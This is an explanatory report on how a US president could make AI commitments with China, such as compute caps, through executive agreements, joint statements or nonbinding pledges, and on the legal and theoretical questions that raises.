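# Executive agreements and informal understandings as alternatives to ratified treaties on AI

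## Treaties, executive agreements and nonbinding understandings

Governments can make promises to each other through treaties that a legislature votes on, but they also have other options. Leaders sign agreements on their own authority, issue joint statements after meetings, announce matching policies, or reach unwritten understandings. Several of these options need no vote. They matter for artificial intelligence because a US president might want to make a promise about it to another state, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model, when two thirds of the Senate would not vote for a treaty.

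Without a ratified treaty, the president could still conclude a binding agreement if ordinary majorities in Congress supported it or if the subject fell within the president's own constitutional powers. The president could also make a nonbinding promise on almost any subject. Whether such a promise would carry weight is harder to determine and depends partly on what the other government thinks it was promised.

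Treaties suit AI poorly. Developers replace their leading models within months, while ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding, can take years or decades. The United States ratified the 1948 Genocide Convention only in 1988 (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*), and the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, from 1966, only in 1992. Few voters or legislators rank an AI treaty high among their concerns, so a senator who ignored one would face little political penalty. Even agreements that an administration badly wants may never reach the Senate. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) quotes the remark to help explain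 why presidents now prefer instruments that need no vote.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

International lawyers and American lawyers use the word "treaty" differently. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". An agreement can meet this definition whatever its title or domestic approval procedure. In the United States, the word usually refers only to agreements that the president may ratify only after two thirds of the senators present have consented, as Article II of the Constitution requires. These are more clearly called Article II treaties.

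The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a treaty in international law, although it was not an Article II treaty because Congress approved it by ordinary votes in both houses. Canada and Mexico had the same legal claims on the United States as they would have had if the Senate had approved it by a two-thirds vote. The lack of such a vote therefore does not by itself make an American promise weaker in international law.

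### The forms, from most to least formal

| Form | Vote needed in the United States | Does international law govern it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present (67 if all 100 are there) | Yes | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiation | Yes | NAFTA, 1992 |
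| Sole executive agreement | None | Yes | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 |
| Formal nonbinding agreement | None | No | Artemis Accords on space exploration, 2020 |
| Joint statement | None | Normally no | US–China Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 |
| Parallel pledges | None | Normally no | US and Soviet cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| Separate readouts | None | No | US and Chinese accounts of their cyber understanding, 2015 |

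An Article II treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can send it to the full Senate or decline to act. Unlike a bill, it does not lapse when a Congress ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the treaty stays with the committee or returns to it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate may also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. A maritime boundary treaty with Cuba has been waiting since 1978. Mulligan reports that successive administrations have kept its terms in operation for decades through a series of two-year executive agreements.

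"Executive agreement" is the American name for a binding international agreement made without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the binding international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements. Most rest on an act of Congress. In a congressional-executive agreement, Congress either authorises the deal in advance by statute, as it did for postal arrangements in 1792, or approves a finished text, as it did with NAFTA. Such agreements have also been used to limit arms, as in the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 on US and Soviet strategic weapons. Some other executive agreements draw their authority from an earlier Article II treaty that provided for them.

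A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers. Most commentators think those powers cover fairly few subjects, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims against them, though presidents use them more broadly in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements for which the State Department cited Article II alone, including a security agreement with Ukraine and one with Ecuador on the status of US forces there.

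International law does not govern the promises in the remaining rows of the table. Formal nonbinding agreements can still look just like treaties, with numbered articles, clauses on starting and ending, and sometimes a procedure for disputes, but the governments do not intend to bind themselves in law. Joint statements are looser and often read like press releases, but each is still a single text that two or more governments have agreed on. They can matter a good deal. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States and China pledged to conduct their relations on principles such as nonaggression and respect for sovereignty, and in another communiqué in 1982, the United States pledged to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

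Parallel pledges have no shared text. Each government declares its own restraint on the understanding that the other will do the same, as George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev did with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Governments can use a similar pattern of separate acts for more routine matters. To set up the EU–US Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for data transfers, the US Commerce Department negotiated with the European Union and then issued a policy in its own name. The European Commission separately decided that the American principles were adequate under EU privacy law.

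A readout is weaker still because it is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not necessarily agreed to. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015, the White House described it in a fact sheet and China described it in a readout. Eight years later, Bradley and colleagues noted that the underlying agreement was still undisclosed. In such a case, outsiders cannot check either government's description against the original. The 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons also reached the public through readouts. Sometimes there may be no written original. US law requires the executive to put binding oral agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally explicit rule for nonbinding oral promises.

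### Binding, approved and precise

An AI agreement can be binding or nonbinding, approved by a legislature or not, and precise or vague, in almost any combination. People often overlook this when they contrast a "real" treaty with a "mere" statement.

A state that breaks a binding agreement is legally responsible for the breach. It may owe reparations, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking a nonbinding agreement has no such legal consequences, although the government may lose trust or face lawful retaliation. Secretary of State Robert Lansing explained the difference to senators in 1919, when they asked about an understanding with Japan over China. He said it was a declaration of policy, good for "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy".

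Whether an international commitment is binding does not depend on whether a legislature approved it. A sole executive agreement binds the country although no legislator has voted on it. Congress can also pass a law to carry out a nonbinding commitment, as it did with the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which implemented the Kimberley Process, an international scheme against the trade in diamonds that finance armed conflict. The statute gave the scheme the force of law inside the United States, but the international commitment remained nonbinding. A president who lacks the votes for an AI treaty could therefore make a nonbinding promise and hope that a later Congress would write its substance into law.

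A nonbinding agreement can be worded more precisely than a binding treaty. In a submission to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the United States said its nonbinding instruments vary widely in formality and specificity. The nonbinding agreement it signed with the Taliban in February 2020 called for all US forces to withdraw by May 1, 2021, a date later moved to August 31. President Biden afterwards argued that missing the second deadline would have brought attacks on American troops, which was a strong reason to comply even though no court could enforce the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but specifies no deadline or number of warheads.

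For AI, precision may matter more than legal status. A nonbinding joint statement could set a numerical limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model and specify how each side would verify the other's compliance. A ratified treaty might commit its parties to nothing more specific than "responsible development". The treaty would have more legal force, but it would be far harder to tell whether anyone had broken it.

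### How lawyers tell whether a promise binds

The same kind of document can be binding or nonbinding, and lawyers have no universally accepted test for telling which. Some look at whether the parties intended to be bound. Others look at the agreement's text, subject and context, and give no independent weight to what its drafters say they intended. The two approaches usually, but not always, lead to the same answer.

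The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has shifted from judging whether a text is binding mainly by its terms and circumstances to asking whether the parties intended to be bound. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) traces the change. In 1978, the Court looked above all at the actual terms of a joint communiqué by Greece and Turkey and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up. It took the same approach in 1994 to the minutes of a meeting that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed. It held that the minutes were a binding agreement and saw no need to consider what either minister might have intended. By 2018, in a case between Bolivia and Chile, it was asking whether the parties had shown an intention to bind themselves, which it was prepared to infer from the words, the subject and the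 conditions of the negotiations. It found no such intention in a declaration that both countries' presidents had signed. The signatories' rank and the ceremony of a summit therefore do little to determine whether a text is binding.

The newest attempt at a common standard is a set of five provisional conclusions from the International Law Commission's drafting committee, which its chair, Fife (2026), presented in June 2026 in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Under these conclusions, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on the participants' common intention. A clause that denies legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, though other provisions might contradict it, such as one that sends disputes to a tribunal. Without such a clause, lawyers are to weigh all the evidence together, case by case. The committee left the list of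 relevant indicators for a later session, so the conclusions offer little help yet with the difficult cases.

Authorities differ on whether to presume that an agreement is binding when its text does not specify. Forteau found that international courts make no presumption either way. Under State Department regulations, as Mulligan described them in 2023, an agreement was presumed binding unless it contained a provision to the contrary or there was clear evidence that the parties intended otherwise. An American lawyer and a foreign counterpart could therefore start from different presumptions about the same text.

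Careful drafting avoids most of this trouble. Robert Dalton, a State Department lawyer, advised in a 1994 memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, that a document's legal status depends on the parties' intent, as shown by its language and context, and not on its title. American negotiators therefore keep "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts and use "should" or "intend to" in nonbinding ones. The United States objects to the phrase "nonbinding agreement" because it believes "agreement" should signal a legal obligation, though scholars still use the phrase. Checking a draft can be quick. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, told Hathaway that the State Department's treaty office typically replies by email, either approving the draft or suggesting a change from "shall" to "intend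 to".

### When the parties disagree: the United States and Mexico in 2019

Two governments can still disagree about whether their agreement is binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom binding, while all three partners regarded them as political commitments. The United States and Mexico later had a similar disagreement over a far more prominent promise in a migration deal.

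On June 7, 2019, the United States and Mexico announced that the United States would send asylum seekers who crossed its southern border back to Mexico while their claims were pending, and that Mexico would admit them. The State Department issued the *U.S.-Mexico Joint Declaration* (2019) as a note to the media, the usual vehicle for a political statement. Its operative verb was "will", which drafters often choose to avoid the legal force of "shall". A week later, Mexico released a supplementary agreement, part of which President Trump had accidentally shown to cameras. According to Shaw (2019), in *Mexico releases full text of migration agreement*, it provided for talks on the definitive terms of "a binding bilateral agreement" on sharing the burden of migration. That wording suggests the governments did not yet have a binding agreement, although it could also mean only that they expected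 a fuller one.

The US government nonetheless treated the deal as legally binding. In *Migration and refugees* (2019), the State Department published both documents in the official series of US treaties and international agreements, with a notice that they had entered into force on the day of signature. When Senator Robert Menendez asked about their status, the department replied in September 2019 that the agreement was binding. Mexico reportedly disagreed, but the evidence for this is thin. Bradley and colleagues rely on a 2021 email in which a US government lawyer told Hathaway that the Mexican government considered the agreement nonbinding.

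This kind of disagreement over legal status can go unnoticed while both sides keep their promises, but it becomes dangerous once one of them stops. If the 2019 text had limited AI training and one government had stopped complying, the other might have seen a breach that entitled it to countermeasures, while the first saw an ordinary policy change that it had always been free to make. The two governments could remove most of that risk by agreeing on one sentence about legal status when they sign, and neither legislature would need to vote on it.

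## What US law lets a president promise and carry out alone

In American law, the power to make an international promise is separate from the power to carry it out. Keeping even a nonbinding promise requires legal power over whoever has to change their behaviour, and in AI that mostly means private companies. A president could promise China that no American developer would exceed a cap on training compute (the computation used to train a model), but no existing statute clearly lets the government impose such a cap on OpenAI or Google.

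### The power to promise

The executive branch claims a broad power to make nonbinding promises. The State Department must now tell Congress what legal authority it relies on for each significant one. The Congressional Research Service found that every statement the department published up to July 2026 cited Article II of the Constitution, which the department says lets the president represent the nation abroad, communicate with foreign governments and choose the form that diplomacy takes. On this view, a president needs no more permission to make a nonbinding promise than to send a diplomatic letter. The reasoning is more than a century old. As Secretary of War under Theodore Roosevelt, William Howard Taft defended an arrangement on jurisdiction in the cities at each end of the Panama Canal as temporary and "revocable at will". Bradley and colleagues recount that later administrations kept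 to it anyway.

Sole executive agreements, which do bind the country, are harder to justify. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court called the president's power to settle international claims this way "narrow and strictly limited". Yet the Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited only the president's "conduct of foreign relations" as authority for economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries, an investment fund with Ukraine and the agreement establishing the Board of Peace. Article II does not contain that phrase, and courts have not defined the power in much detail. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* is much stricter, arguing that agreements made without the Senate must be of minor importance or they would defeat the purpose of the two-thirds vote.

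Scholars who accept that presidents may make nonbinding promises disagree about the source of the power, which affects its limits. *"Political" Commitments & the Constitution* (Hollis and Newcomer, 2009) finds no explicit support for the power in the Constitution's text or original meaning. It derives the power from long practice between the branches, constitutional structure and practical benefit, and concludes that Congress may oversee it. Congress would usually need only to be informed. Its approval would be necessary in the rare cases when a text was exceptionally formal, substantive and organised, or so close to existing legal obligations that it looked like a way around the treaty process.

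Ramsey, in *Political Commitments and Executive Power* (2009), read Article II's grant of "executive power" to the president as covering any foreign affairs power that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere. George Washington relied on it to proclaim American neutrality without asking Congress. Ramsey agreed that nonbinding pledges are a way around a rigid treaty process, but he saw little conflict with the Constitution's text. Hollis and Newcomer replied in *Political Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2009) that such pledges often concern subjects the Constitution gives to Congress, such as financial regulation and immigration, and that "executive power" does not cover all of them.

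A cap on commercial AI training would fall into this disputed area, since Congress has the power to regulate commerce. Under Ramsey's theory, the president could promise it alone. Under Hollis and Newcomer's theory, the case for a vote would get stronger with each feature that made the cap credible to China, such as exact numbers, inspections and a joint commission to settle complaints. A vague statement of shared concern would not raise this problem.

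Ramsey later became more wary. In the abstract of a 2016 essay, reprinted by the Tenth Amendment Center, he accepted that presidents may make nonbinding agreements but doubted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement were proper uses of that power. He warned that without safeguards, presidents could use it to evade the Senate. His test, as he restated it for the Center, is whether the agreement is truly nonbinding and all parties clearly understand it that way. A president who told the Senate that an AI deal was only a political commitment while letting China believe it was legally binding would fail that test.

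### Section 33 and limits on arms

Congress has restricted promises about weapons more tightly. The current text of section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), applies to action under that statute or "any other Act". It forbids the executive to "obligate" the country to cut or cap its military forces or "armaments" in "a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are an Article II treaty and "further affirmative legislation by the Congress". Ordinary majorities in both houses are therefore enough to approve such an obligation, as they were for the SALT I Interim Agreement.

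Until 1994 the section was broader. It covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces, with no test of military significance, and it applied to action under "any other law". It now says "Act" instead of "law", so the executive can argue that the section does not cover an agreement resting solely on the president's constitutional powers. The Senate resisted that conclusion in 2010, when it consented to the New START nuclear treaty and declared that further agreements of this kind could be made only as Article II treaties, though such a declaration does not amend the statute.

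The word "obligate" in section 33 matters most for informal deals. A nonbinding promise creates no legal obligation, so executive lawyers can treat it as outside the section, an argument that dates from the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s. The text favours that reading, despite the objection that it would let a president cut the armed forces through an informal deal. A president who wanted to limit military AI without a vote would therefore have good reason to keep the promise nonbinding.

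Whether a binding version would need a treaty or a statute depends on its subject. A limit on the number of autonomous drones clearly would. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is less clear, because it would restrict how the armed forces operate without removing any weapon. If the Pentagon already intended to keep humans in control, the promise would change little in practice, and a court or senator might not find the limit "militarily significant".

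A binding cap on commercial training compute would probably fall outside section 33, because a data centre is not an armament in ordinary usage. A neighbouring provision, 22 U.S.C. 2576, supports this reading. It lists programmes for "armaments" separately from programmes for "technology with potential military application", so Congress evidently distinguished the two. The argument is weaker if the cap also covers models trained by or for the military. Senators could also argue that a model capable of breaking into defended networks is itself a weapon, or that a cap on the firms that supply the Pentagon indirectly limits American arms. Negotiators could reduce the legal risk by excluding military systems, but another government might then consider the cap worthless.

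A court might never settle these questions. The Congressional Research Service notes that in disputes over international agreements, courts have often found that plaintiffs lack standing, the legal right to sue. Legislators would have to enforce section 33 mainly through hearings, budgets and votes on the president's nominees.

### What the executive must report to Congress

A president who can make a promise without a congressional vote may still have to disclose it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force, but it did not cover nonbinding promises. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and since September 2023 the secretary has had to report both binding agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments" every month, with their texts and a detailed description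 of the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

A nonbinding instrument qualifies for reporting to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department supplied the diplomatic notes in its May report.

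The State Department (2023) set the criteria for significance in a rule that carries out the amendment. They include an instrument's importance to relations with another country, whether it presents a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. A written US–China promise to limit AI would easily meet several of these criteria.

Congress exempted from reporting any nonbinding instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Some legal scholars suspect that many instruments go unreported as a result. The exemption depends on the authority behind an instrument, so a military subject alone does not trigger it. The State Department reported a multilateral *Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, citing the president's general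 power over diplomacy. If the Pentagon had negotiated a similar text with a foreign defence ministry on its own authority, Congress might never have received it.

Other reported instruments include a memorandum of understanding with Iran, signed in Islamabad on June 17, 2026, arrangements for sending migrants to third countries, and memoranda with Poland and Romania on foreign information manipulation. Reporting has been uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that reports be more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security law site, sued over late and missing publications, and on August 31 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge found that being deprived of information the law requires the department to publish was enough of an injury to give the publisher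 standing. If that reasoning stands, outsiders may be able to force the government to publish an AI promise even though they could not challenge the promise itself.

The amendment also requires the State Department to describe any new statute or regulation it expects to need for carrying out an instrument, according to an explanation in the Congressional Record (2022). In its January 2026 list, the department said it expected to need none unless it noted otherwise (State Department, 2026). A promise to restrict private AI developers would very likely need a new statute or regulation.

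### Carrying out a promise at home

A president can carry out some AI promises by giving orders. As head of the executive branch and commander-in-chief, the president can tell the armed forces to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, or tell a government laboratory not to train a certain kind of model, as long as no statute requires otherwise. The president needs a legal basis to give such orders to private developers.

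To stop a company's training run under a nonbinding statement with China, a president would need power that an existing statute already gives the executive, a new statute, or the company's consent. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) arose after the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it so alone. The United States had an undisputed international obligation in *Medellín*, under treaties the Senate had approved,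 so a president relying on a nonbinding statement would have a weaker claim.

**Export licensing.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president wide power over sales of advanced technology abroad. The Commerce Department used this power in November 2026, without a vote in Congress, to restrict remote access to American AI chips. It filed the rule on November 16 and put it into effect three days later, before taking public comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

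Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold, which can apply across several linked data centres, is 12 million points of total processing performance (a measure of chip capability), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

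A president could relax such a rule almost as quickly in return for Chinese restraint. The same rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025, months after its publication. It also removed the export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A later administration could restore that classification and control which models leave the country, but export law would not let it stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

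**Government purchasing.** A president can make restraint in AI development a condition of federal contracts. Courts have accepted contract conditions that are closely enough tied to economical and efficient purchasing. In 1979 an appeals court let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards, but in 2022 other courts blocked President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' staff. A condition on the safety of models that agencies buy would be easier to defend than a cap covering every model a supplier trains. A developer could avoid either condition by giving up government work.

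The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others and collect information from industry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the act to make developers report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try to go further under the act's power to allocate materials and facilities for national defence, for example by directing scarce chips away from the largest training runs. Developers would argue that Congress meant the act to increase defence production, not to restrict an industry. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The act is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring reports that could help verify a cap on training, but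 it is doubtful that a president could use it to impose the cap.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests. That could cover a Chinese company's purchase of computing time or a foreign investment in an American laboratory. The act is poorly suited to restricting training done in the United States with American money. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. The president can still block transactions, but the ruling makes novel readings of the act riskier. The act also exempts informational materials, which is one reason federal judges stopped restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Developers might claim the same protection for models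 or their output.

### The companies' consent

Where statutes don't give the president enough authority to require something of AI companies, he can ask them to agree to it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text that calls for internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the measures into law.

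The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The accord shows that a president can get leading developers to accept common procedures within months. However, they have not accepted a limit on what they train, which would be a far greater concession, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

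In the early 1970s the State Department obtained promises from Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. An appeals court upheld the practice in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974) because the promises were unenforceable and did not conflict with the trade statutes. A president could seek similar pledges from American AI companies to match a promise to China. But competitors who agree to hold back together risk antitrust suits. The Defense Production Act provides a defence against such suits for voluntary agreements made under its procedures, so it may be more useful for protecting a cap the companies accept than for imposing one they reject. China would still have to trust the companies, which could withdraw their pledges and would have made no promise to China itself.

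### How informal deals become law

Congress can grant the legal authority to carry out a promise after a president has made it, as it did for the Kimberley Process on diamonds. Governments adopted the scheme in November 2002, and Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act the following April. Until then, the United States had relied on emergency orders against diamonds from particular countries. The new law banned all trade in rough diamonds outside the scheme. Legislators faced little opposition because campaigners had made "blood diamonds" a public cause and much of the industry wanted the scheme. By contrast, an AI cap would have powerful opponents among the companies it restricted.

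US bank regulators have carried out an informal international agreement without a new statute. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The standard had no legal force, but American regulators adopted it in binding rules in 1989, using powers over bank capital that Congress had given them in 1983. Such powers do not guarantee adoption. After heavy opposition from banks, regulators did not finalise their 2023 proposal for the last parts of the later Basel III standards. Still, the Basel model suggests that Congress could prepare for an informal AI deal by creating a regulator with broad powers before negotiations begin.

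Three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law, would do some of this. The news site Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That could help a president keep a promise about releases, but it would not clearly cover training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the government the power it would need to cap training. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18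 months.

Congress can also take powers away. It probably could not stop a president from discussing chip controls with China, but it could stop the president from lifting them. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress passed a law moving commercial satellites onto the stricter munitions list. Presidents could not move them back until Congress restored that discretion in a law signed in 2013, which kept the ban on exports to China. Congress could also write chip thresholds into law, or require a waiting period in which it could vote to block a licence. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require such a waiting period. A president can veto such bills, so Congress would need either a two-thirds vote in both houses or to include the measure in legislation that the president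 felt compelled to sign. The president could then no longer offer, on their own authority, the concession that China may want most.

### Ratification in China

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of its legislature, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. The treaty procedure law of 1990 lists which ones need ratification: political treaties such as those on peace or friendship, agreements on territory, extradition and judicial assistance, any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law, and any that the parties make subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many other agreements, and some need only registration. Joint statements that create no legal obligations fall outside these procedures.

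A binding AI agreement would therefore not automatically go to the Standing Committee, but it would if Beijing classed it as political, if it contradicted an existing statute or if the two governments wrote ratification into the text. The Communist Party's leadership controls the committee's agenda, so a vote there would pose little obstacle to an agreement that Xi Jinping had already accepted. China could offer to ratify a text that an American president could not realistically get through the Senate. If the two governments settled for a nonbinding statement instead, they would be doing so more because of American constraints than Chinese ones.

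## Why states choose informal promises and when theory says they hold

A difficult ratification vote is only one reason governments prefer informal promises. China's leaders could get almost any agreement ratified, and they still sign joint statements. The standard explanation comes from Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). Lipson used "informal" for nearly everything short of a ratified treaty, including legally binding executive agreements. He thought governments chose such agreements to reach a deal quickly, to be able to change it later, to avoid a formal and visible pledge, or to avoid ratification.

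### Speed, secrecy and easy revision

Governments sometimes choose informal deals even on important subjects. Kennedy and Khrushchev did so in October 1962 because they needed to end the Cuban missile crisis quickly. Kennedy accepted the terms of a letter Khrushchev had sent the day before, under which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would not invade the island. The removal of American missiles from Turkey was too sensitive to put in writing, so the president's brother Robert discussed it with the Soviet ambassador in person. OPEC's members keep their oil production quotas informal so that they can adjust them as the market changes, even though the quotas are central to their economies.

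Lipson expected arms control to take the form of treaties. Strategic weapons took years to build and were hard to hide, so each side could predict fairly well what it would give up under a limit. Negotiators made the prediction easier by covering only known weapons and setting an expiry date. AI has few of these features. A new training method can change what a given amount of computation produces, so it is hard to predict what a state would give up by accepting a limit. By Lipson's reasoning, the United States and China would have grounds to prefer an informal limit on AI even if the Senate were certain to approve a treaty.

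Secrecy can cause problems, as Lipson illustrated with two cases. Before the First World War, Britain and France made secret commitments that could not deter Germany because it did not know about them, and the two governments came to understand their obligations to each other differently. In the early Cold War, West European governments joined an American embargo on the Soviet bloc but insisted on secrecy because the policy was unpopular at home. Congress did not believe they were cooperating and passed a law to cut off aid to allies that did not join. Similarly, if a president hid an AI understanding with China, Congress might unknowingly tighten the chip controls he had promised to relax.

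Lipson's account mostly concerns what suits the agreement. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) puts more weight on what suits the negotiators. Executives may choose informality because legislators would block anything formal, or because it leaves them freer to run foreign policy. If two governments want different forms, the more powerful one may get its way. An informal AI deal might therefore be the best available design, or only the one that suited the stronger negotiator.

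### Legal form, depth and the cost of a breach

Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) calls an arrangement "hard" if its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply them. Relaxing any of these features makes it softer. A nonbinding cap on training compute could still be fairly hard if a joint inspectorate had the authority to decide whether a training run had exceeded it. Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reason to prefer soft arrangements, which are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and leave more room to deal with uncertainty.

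Governments that insist on a binding text may end up with shallower obligations or weaker monitoring, because they are more careful about what they accept in one. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) separates an agreement's legal status from its depth and its provisions for monitoring. Depth is how far the agreement requires governments to depart from what they would have done anyway. An agreement is either legally binding or not, while depth and monitoring are matters of degree.

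This trade-off makes compliance records hard to interpret. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Perfect compliance with a ratified AI treaty would mean little if every model that developers planned to train already fell under its cap.

Two governments might prefer a nonbinding text to a binding one even if both contained the same obligations. Large companies, by contrast, rarely leave an important final contract unenforceable. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) explains this difference mainly by what happens after a breach. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which does not help the injured state, and retaliation hurts both sides. Binding form therefore makes a breach less likely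 but increases the two states' combined losses if one occurs.

A made-up example shows how this can favour a nonbinding promise. Suppose the two states together lose 12 from a breach if the promise is nonbinding and 22 if it is binding. If making the promise binding reduces the chance of a breach from 30 to 20 percent, the expected loss rises from 3.6 to 4.4, and the states are better off with the nonbinding promise. If it reduces the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 2.2, and the binding promise is better. The choice therefore depends on how much legal status deters cheating, which is hard to know in advance for a technology that no arms agreement has yet limited.

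Guzman and Meyer also argued that a nonbinding rule is easier to update when one state can lead the way. Suppose the United States and China had capped training compute and developers then learned to build equally dangerous models with far less of it. One government could abandon the cap, adopt a limit based on tests of what models can do, and hope the other followed. It would face a smaller penalty for moving first if the cap were nonbinding. But a government could also abandon the cap to get ahead and call this an update.

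### What the other side learns from a ratification vote

US presidents sometimes seek a Senate vote that they could have avoided. Setear (2002) argued that they accept the risk of delay, amendment or defeat to show other governments that they are serious. A promise is easy to make, so a partner learns little from hearing one. Winning Senate approval takes months of work, and a president who expected to break the promise would have less reason to do it. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, made a similar argument about Article II treaties. She predicted that presidents would use them for the agreements with the highest benefits, where a partner's trust matters most, and tested this on US agreements from 1980 to 1999.

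A vote can also show how much support a promise has beyond the president. Lipson warned that avoiding public debate "conceals the depth of national support for an agreement". Debate can also add to that support by bringing together the legislators, officials and private groups who will later defend the deal. An informal promise may have as much support, but the other government has less evidence of it.

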